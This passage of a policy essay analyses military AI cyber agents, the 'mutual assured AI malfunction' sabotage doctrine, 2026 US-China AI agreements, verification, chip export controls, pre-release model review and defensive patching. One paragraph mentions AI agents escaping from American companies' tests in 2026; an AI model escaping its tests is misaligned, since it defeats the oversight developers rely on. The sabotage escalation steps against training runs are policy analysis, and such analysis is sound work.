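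AI has a similar problem with rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An open product reaches that number quickly. GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts within five months, according to a commentary from Fudan University. A secret cyber agent that ran 300 operations a year would take a century to reach 30,000. Testers can run more trials on simulated networks, but those trials cover only situations the designers thought of.

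Classification also prevents a model's developers, who know it best, from seeing how it behaves in military use. Claude's military version recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If the model had malfunctioned on a classified network, Anthropic would have found out only if the Pentagon told it. A closely related model in civilian use, such as in a hospital, might have had the same fault.

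Secrecy also limits what outside researchers can study. The war-game experiments used commercial models because nobody could publish results from the versions that commanders use. The NSA's trials of Mythos against well-protected foreign networks may be the best evidence of how much frontier AI adds to a state's hacking ability, but the public knows about them only from anonymous officials. Some of those officials wanted to keep the model.

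Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because an enemy could use a published list of an agent's failures to detect or confuse it. But much of what outsiders need to know is less sensitive, such as whether an agent has ever gone outside its permitted network and whether anyone independent of the programme has tested it. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes success rates, costs and the main weaknesses of its tests without revealing a usable attack.

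## What could slow or redirect the cycle

To slow the cycle, a measure must reduce the conflict, the advantage that better AI gives, government spending on AI, the effect of that spending on frontier AI development, or the rivalry between states. Publishing an agent's test record might make the agent safer, but it would not make governments want fewer agents. The most ambitious proposal would use cyberattacks to restrain the rivalry.

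### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain the means to dominate it. If every state expects this, none gains by starting such a project. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it already roughly describes the situation of the AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

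The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project, then quietly spoil its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply. Bombing the data centre would be a last resort. To keep this arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain the steps to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities.

In an ordinary race, each side tries to speed itself up and slow its rival down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence would slow both. MAIM would therefore slow the rivalry if it worked, but it works only if states can see a dangerous project, reach it, delay it by a useful amount, and do so without starting a war. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%.

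The hardest part of stopping a rival's AI project may be detecting it. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a bid for AI dominance could look like a company training its next product. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the MAIM proposal with a 2023 article in which the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Such schemes depend on outsiders being able to detect some level of progress and interrupt it before AI becomes smarter than people. If algorithms now matter more than computing, as Jared Kaplan's account suggests, the decisive step may be hard to detect by satellite.

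A nervous state could also mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. If two states each have a 5% chance per year of making this mistake, the chance of at least one mistake over ten years is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that this uncertainty keeps MAIM from settling into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

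Sabotaging a rival's AI project gets harder as laboratories improve their security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a sabotage regime is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough ability to do damage. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, and many of the same protections would keep out foreign saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

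The delay might also be short. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips, so a hacker who destroyed the run on its last day would set the rival back about a month if it still had its data, methods and staff. Secretly corrupting the model could cause a longer delay, because the victim might build on it before noticing the damage. Bombing the building would cause a longer delay still, but it can backfire. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and better hidden nuclear weapons programme, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has shown from Iraqi sources.

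There is better evidence that retaliation would stay limited, at least at first. States have usually answered cyber operations with restraint, and sabotaging an AI training run kills nobody. But that record comes from disputes over stolen files and disrupted services. A government that believed it was about to lose its independence, or that it was a month away from permanent superiority, would have far more reason to retaliate.

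The forecaster Peter Wildeford rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to such critics that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anybody recommends it, so governments should channel that temptation into something stable. The claim that the temptation will exist is persuasive, and Katzke and Futerman's argument that racing defeats itself rests on the same danger. But making the situation stable would still require the visibility and shared thresholds that the critics say are missing.

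Threatening cyberattacks on rivals' AI projects would increase cyber conflict even if it worked as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their capacity for such attacks, and a credible threat requires pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a rival's data centres and their power supply before any crisis. Maintaining that access would give agencies another reason to want capable AI agents. The rival could not easily tell whether an intruder in a power company meant to cut power to a data centre or to the city next to it.

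### Eleven norms and a power cut

States have also tried to reduce cyber conflict through agreements rather than threats. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should not violate their obligations under international law by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. The same day, hackers whom American prosecutors later identified as Russian military officers cut off electricity in western Ukraine.

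Russia stayed in the process, and the other members didn't expel it. All UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent forum on the subject. NotPetya and the attack on Viasat's modems both happened between the first agreement and the last. The norms give victims a shared standard for accusing an attacker, which has some value, but there is no penalty for ignoring them. They also don't cover much of the conflict, including spying. An intruder who hides in a power grid for five years without switching anything off can argue that nothing has been damaged.

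A narrower deal did somewhat better. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its companies. The security firm FireEye later found that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, although the fall began in mid-2014, before the deal. American indictments, the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganisation of his army may all have contributed. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Pressure and a clear rule can therefore change, for a few years, what state hackers steal, but the deal is weak evidence that a treaty could stop them from preparing for war.

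The first agreement between American and Chinese leaders on military AI was even narrower. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement also had no provision for verification. Its main use may have been to show that the two governments were willing to discuss the subject.

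### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | Agreed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Talks between the two governments on AI | Who would lead them, and on which subjects |
| September, Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents to report |
| November, Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary | Whether this includes cyber operations, and how to check it |

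After the first meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only an agreement to hold talks (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). A commentary from Fudan University noted that the two countries' trade negotiators would mainly coordinate the talks, which its scholars considered practical because those teams already met often. But trade negotiators have no authority over state hackers, and the agenda for the September talks excluded chip export controls, the AI subject closest to trade (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

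The United States and China used different terms for the technology in their September announcements. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also promised to work faster on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

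The incident channel could still be useful if AI agents escape from American companies' tests again, as they did in 2026. If one got into a Chinese power company, a quick warning from Washington could help Beijing stop it and might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. A government is less likely to warn about a military agent, because it would be admitting to an operation. Hotlines also fail if the other side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

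The November understanding sounds the most relevant to autonomous weapons. Describing it on television, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The difference matters a great deal for cyber conflict, because copying a ministry's files or renewing access to a water company's systems is hardly a major military action, and civilian spies do much of this work. On the narrower reading, a state could let an autonomous agent do nearly everything short of cutting off the power.

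In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier in the month, he had said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Shared methods could reduce accidents in both countries without slowing AI development in either. During the week of the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

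### Counting missiles and checking software

A serious limit on military AI would need verification, and missiles are easier to verify than software because they are large, come from known factories, and take a long time to copy. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other. Inspectors don't have to visit every site. If a state has cheated at 10 of its 100 sites and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have about a 90% chance of visiting at least one of the ten.

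Inspectors can check missiles by sampling because each missile is in one place. AI models are harder to check because even one with a trillion parameters fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a state that shows inspectors one copy may keep others. The model also looks the same whether its owner uses it to repair software or to attack it, and a few days of extra training after the inspectors leave can remove its safeguards. Demonstrating a cyber agent's abilities would reveal the software flaws it exploits.

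Most serious proposals therefore call for tracking chips and electricity use. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 draws about 150 megawatts, as much as a large factory, and would be visible in satellite images and power company records. A state could do the same 10²⁶ operations with 10,000 chips drawing 15 megawatts, which would be much easier to hide, but it would take almost ten months. Two governments could probably verify a limit on the very largest training runs reasonably well, but they could not verify a ban on autonomous cyber agents, because adapting an existing model takes far fewer chips than training one.

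Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the agreed rules, which would keep the rival's secrets safe. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and each would suspect the other of having tampered with it. The inspector also could not check a data centre that its host had not declared.

### Chip controls

Export controls limit how much AI a rival's money can buy. Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules repeatedly since, partly to close gaps and partly to allow some sales. One large gap let a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip rent the same chip over the internet, in a data centre in another country.

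In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on 19 November. The BIS (2026) announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for a Commerce rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that advanced chips now need a licence if they go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

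US export controls have kept computing scarce in China but have also pushed its companies towards efficient models and domestic chips. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy because it wants to build its own. He thinks its chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls will keep working for some time, but they will weaken as China makes more of its own chips.

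Chip export controls do little to prevent cyber operations. Getting through Zero Energy typically cost GPT-6.2 Astra $168, enough to rent one chip for 84 hours at $2 an hour. If China had a model that was as good and cost as much to run, the sixteen H100s that a Chinese military laboratory sought in 2025 could support four or five such intrusions a day, and 3,500 chips could support a thousand. No plausible export rule would leave China with fewer than 3,500.

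Chip controls also restrain only one rival. They could slow the whole cycle only if the United States used its lead to slow down as well.

### A review that exempts open models

The American government has also begun to look at new models before their release. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets the government see certain models up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. Trump had rejected a stronger draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns (BGR, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*).

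The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA set a classified threshold of hacking ability that determines which models are covered (McDermott, 2026, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). In August the White House showed companies the detailed framework. It covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities and exempts American open-weight models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The White House was still keeping the framework secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

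The order expressly disclaims any power to license models (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026), but Conner, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), calls the result a de facto licensing system. His description has some merit because companies told reporters that skipping the review would be risky, and they had recently watched the Pentagon try to shut Anthropic out of military work. A secret rule that companies are afraid to refuse can restrain them more than its text suggests. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the government is using its early access to check safety or for something else.

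That access might even feed the cycle. The NSA, which tests foreign networks for weaknesses, helps decide which models the government should see first. If its hackers can use what its reviewers learn, a review meant to protect Americans also gives an intelligence service a month's head start with each new model. By June, the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That month, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that companies were releasing "cyber weapons" such as Mythos, and said they had a duty to be careful (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

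The exemption for open-weight models is the largest gap, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. The exemption is defensible while American open-weight models are no better at hacking than Chinese ones, which are outside the review anyway, because delaying the American models would burden their makers and protect nobody. That reasoning no longer holds once an American open-weight model is clearly better at hacking than anything else a criminal can download. Xinhua's sources said that open-weight models might face review after such a breakthrough, but someone would have to detect the breakthrough before release, and the review meant to do that exempts open-weight models.

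A review like this can delay the spread of a capability by weeks. It hardly slows the development of more advanced models, because a company can keep training its next model while officials test the last one.

### How long a head start do defenders need?

Giving defenders strong models first reduces what an attacker gains from the same models. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the June order supports the idea with a clearinghouse for AI cyber security and wider access to defensive tools for state and local authorities (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Whether a head start is long enough depends on how fast users install repairs. If each user has a constant chance of installing a repair on any given day, and the average wait is T months, the share protected after a head start of H months is

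1 − e^(−H ÷ T)

The table covers periods of one month, which the government's review allows, and four to seven months, which is how far open-weight models have trailed closed ones. It is based on the optimistic assumption that every repair is ready on the first day.

| Average wait for a repair | After 1 month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 63% | 98% | over 99% |
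| 3 months | 28% | 74% | 90% |
| 12 months | 8% | 28% | 44% |

In the earlier pool-of-flaws example, better tools on both sides always favoured the attacker if fewer than half of the repairs arrived in time. An organisation that takes a year on average to repair a flaw stays below half even with a seven-month head start. Most hospitals and water companies would gain more from repairing flaws faster than from persuading an AI company to hold back a model for longer.

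Automatic patching shortens the delay before fixes are installed, but it also means a faulty or malicious update can reach many machines at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing airlines to ground flights and hospitals to postpone operations. The NotPetya malware also arrived in a software update. Sending each update to a small group of machines before the rest catches many mistakes but slows delivery somewhat. Careful checks on who can issue updates make sabotage harder.

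Software is safer when it has fewer flaws to patch. Google began writing new Android code in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. AI could speed up rewriting older software in these languages, including software whose owners can't afford to rewrite it by hand.

Putting defence first would redirect the cycle more than slow it, because demand for AI would not fall. Banks, software makers and utilities would buy strong models to search their own code for vulnerabilities, and AI companies would train better ones to sell to them. Civilian customers would provide more of the money, and more of the work would go into repairs.

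### Power stations that people can run by hand

Attackers have less reason to target infrastructure that can work without networks. When hackers cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 by opening circuit breakers, engineers restored it by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. After ransomware locked its computers in 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept much of its production going by switching to manual work, though the attack still cost it tens of millions of dollars.

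Dubber and Lazar recommend this kind of "analogue resilience" against autonomous agents in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. Unlike the other defences, it doesn't require anyone to find the flaw or the intruder. A spring-loaded valve opens when the pressure gets too high, however clever the attacker is. Digital safety systems can be hacked. In 2017, hackers got into the safety controllers meant to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency.

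Manual backups are also among the most clearly defensive measures a state can take against cyberattack. A rival can see that a hand-operated valve can't be used to break into its networks, so it has no need to respond with a new weapon. But the reassurance is imperfect, because a country that could withstand retaliation might feel freer to attack. Critics have long raised the same objection to missile defence.

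The method does nothing against spying, and it doesn't suit every system. No crew could balance a grid with millions of solar panels and batteries by hand, or run a mobile phone network on paper. Where the method works, it needs spare parts and staff who practise, and a company that pays for them gets little of the benefit in a normal year. Somebody therefore has to require or fund it, and the American record on that is poor. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the requirement in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. The $46.0 billion the Pentagon wanted for AI infrastructure would come to about $920,000 for each of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems.
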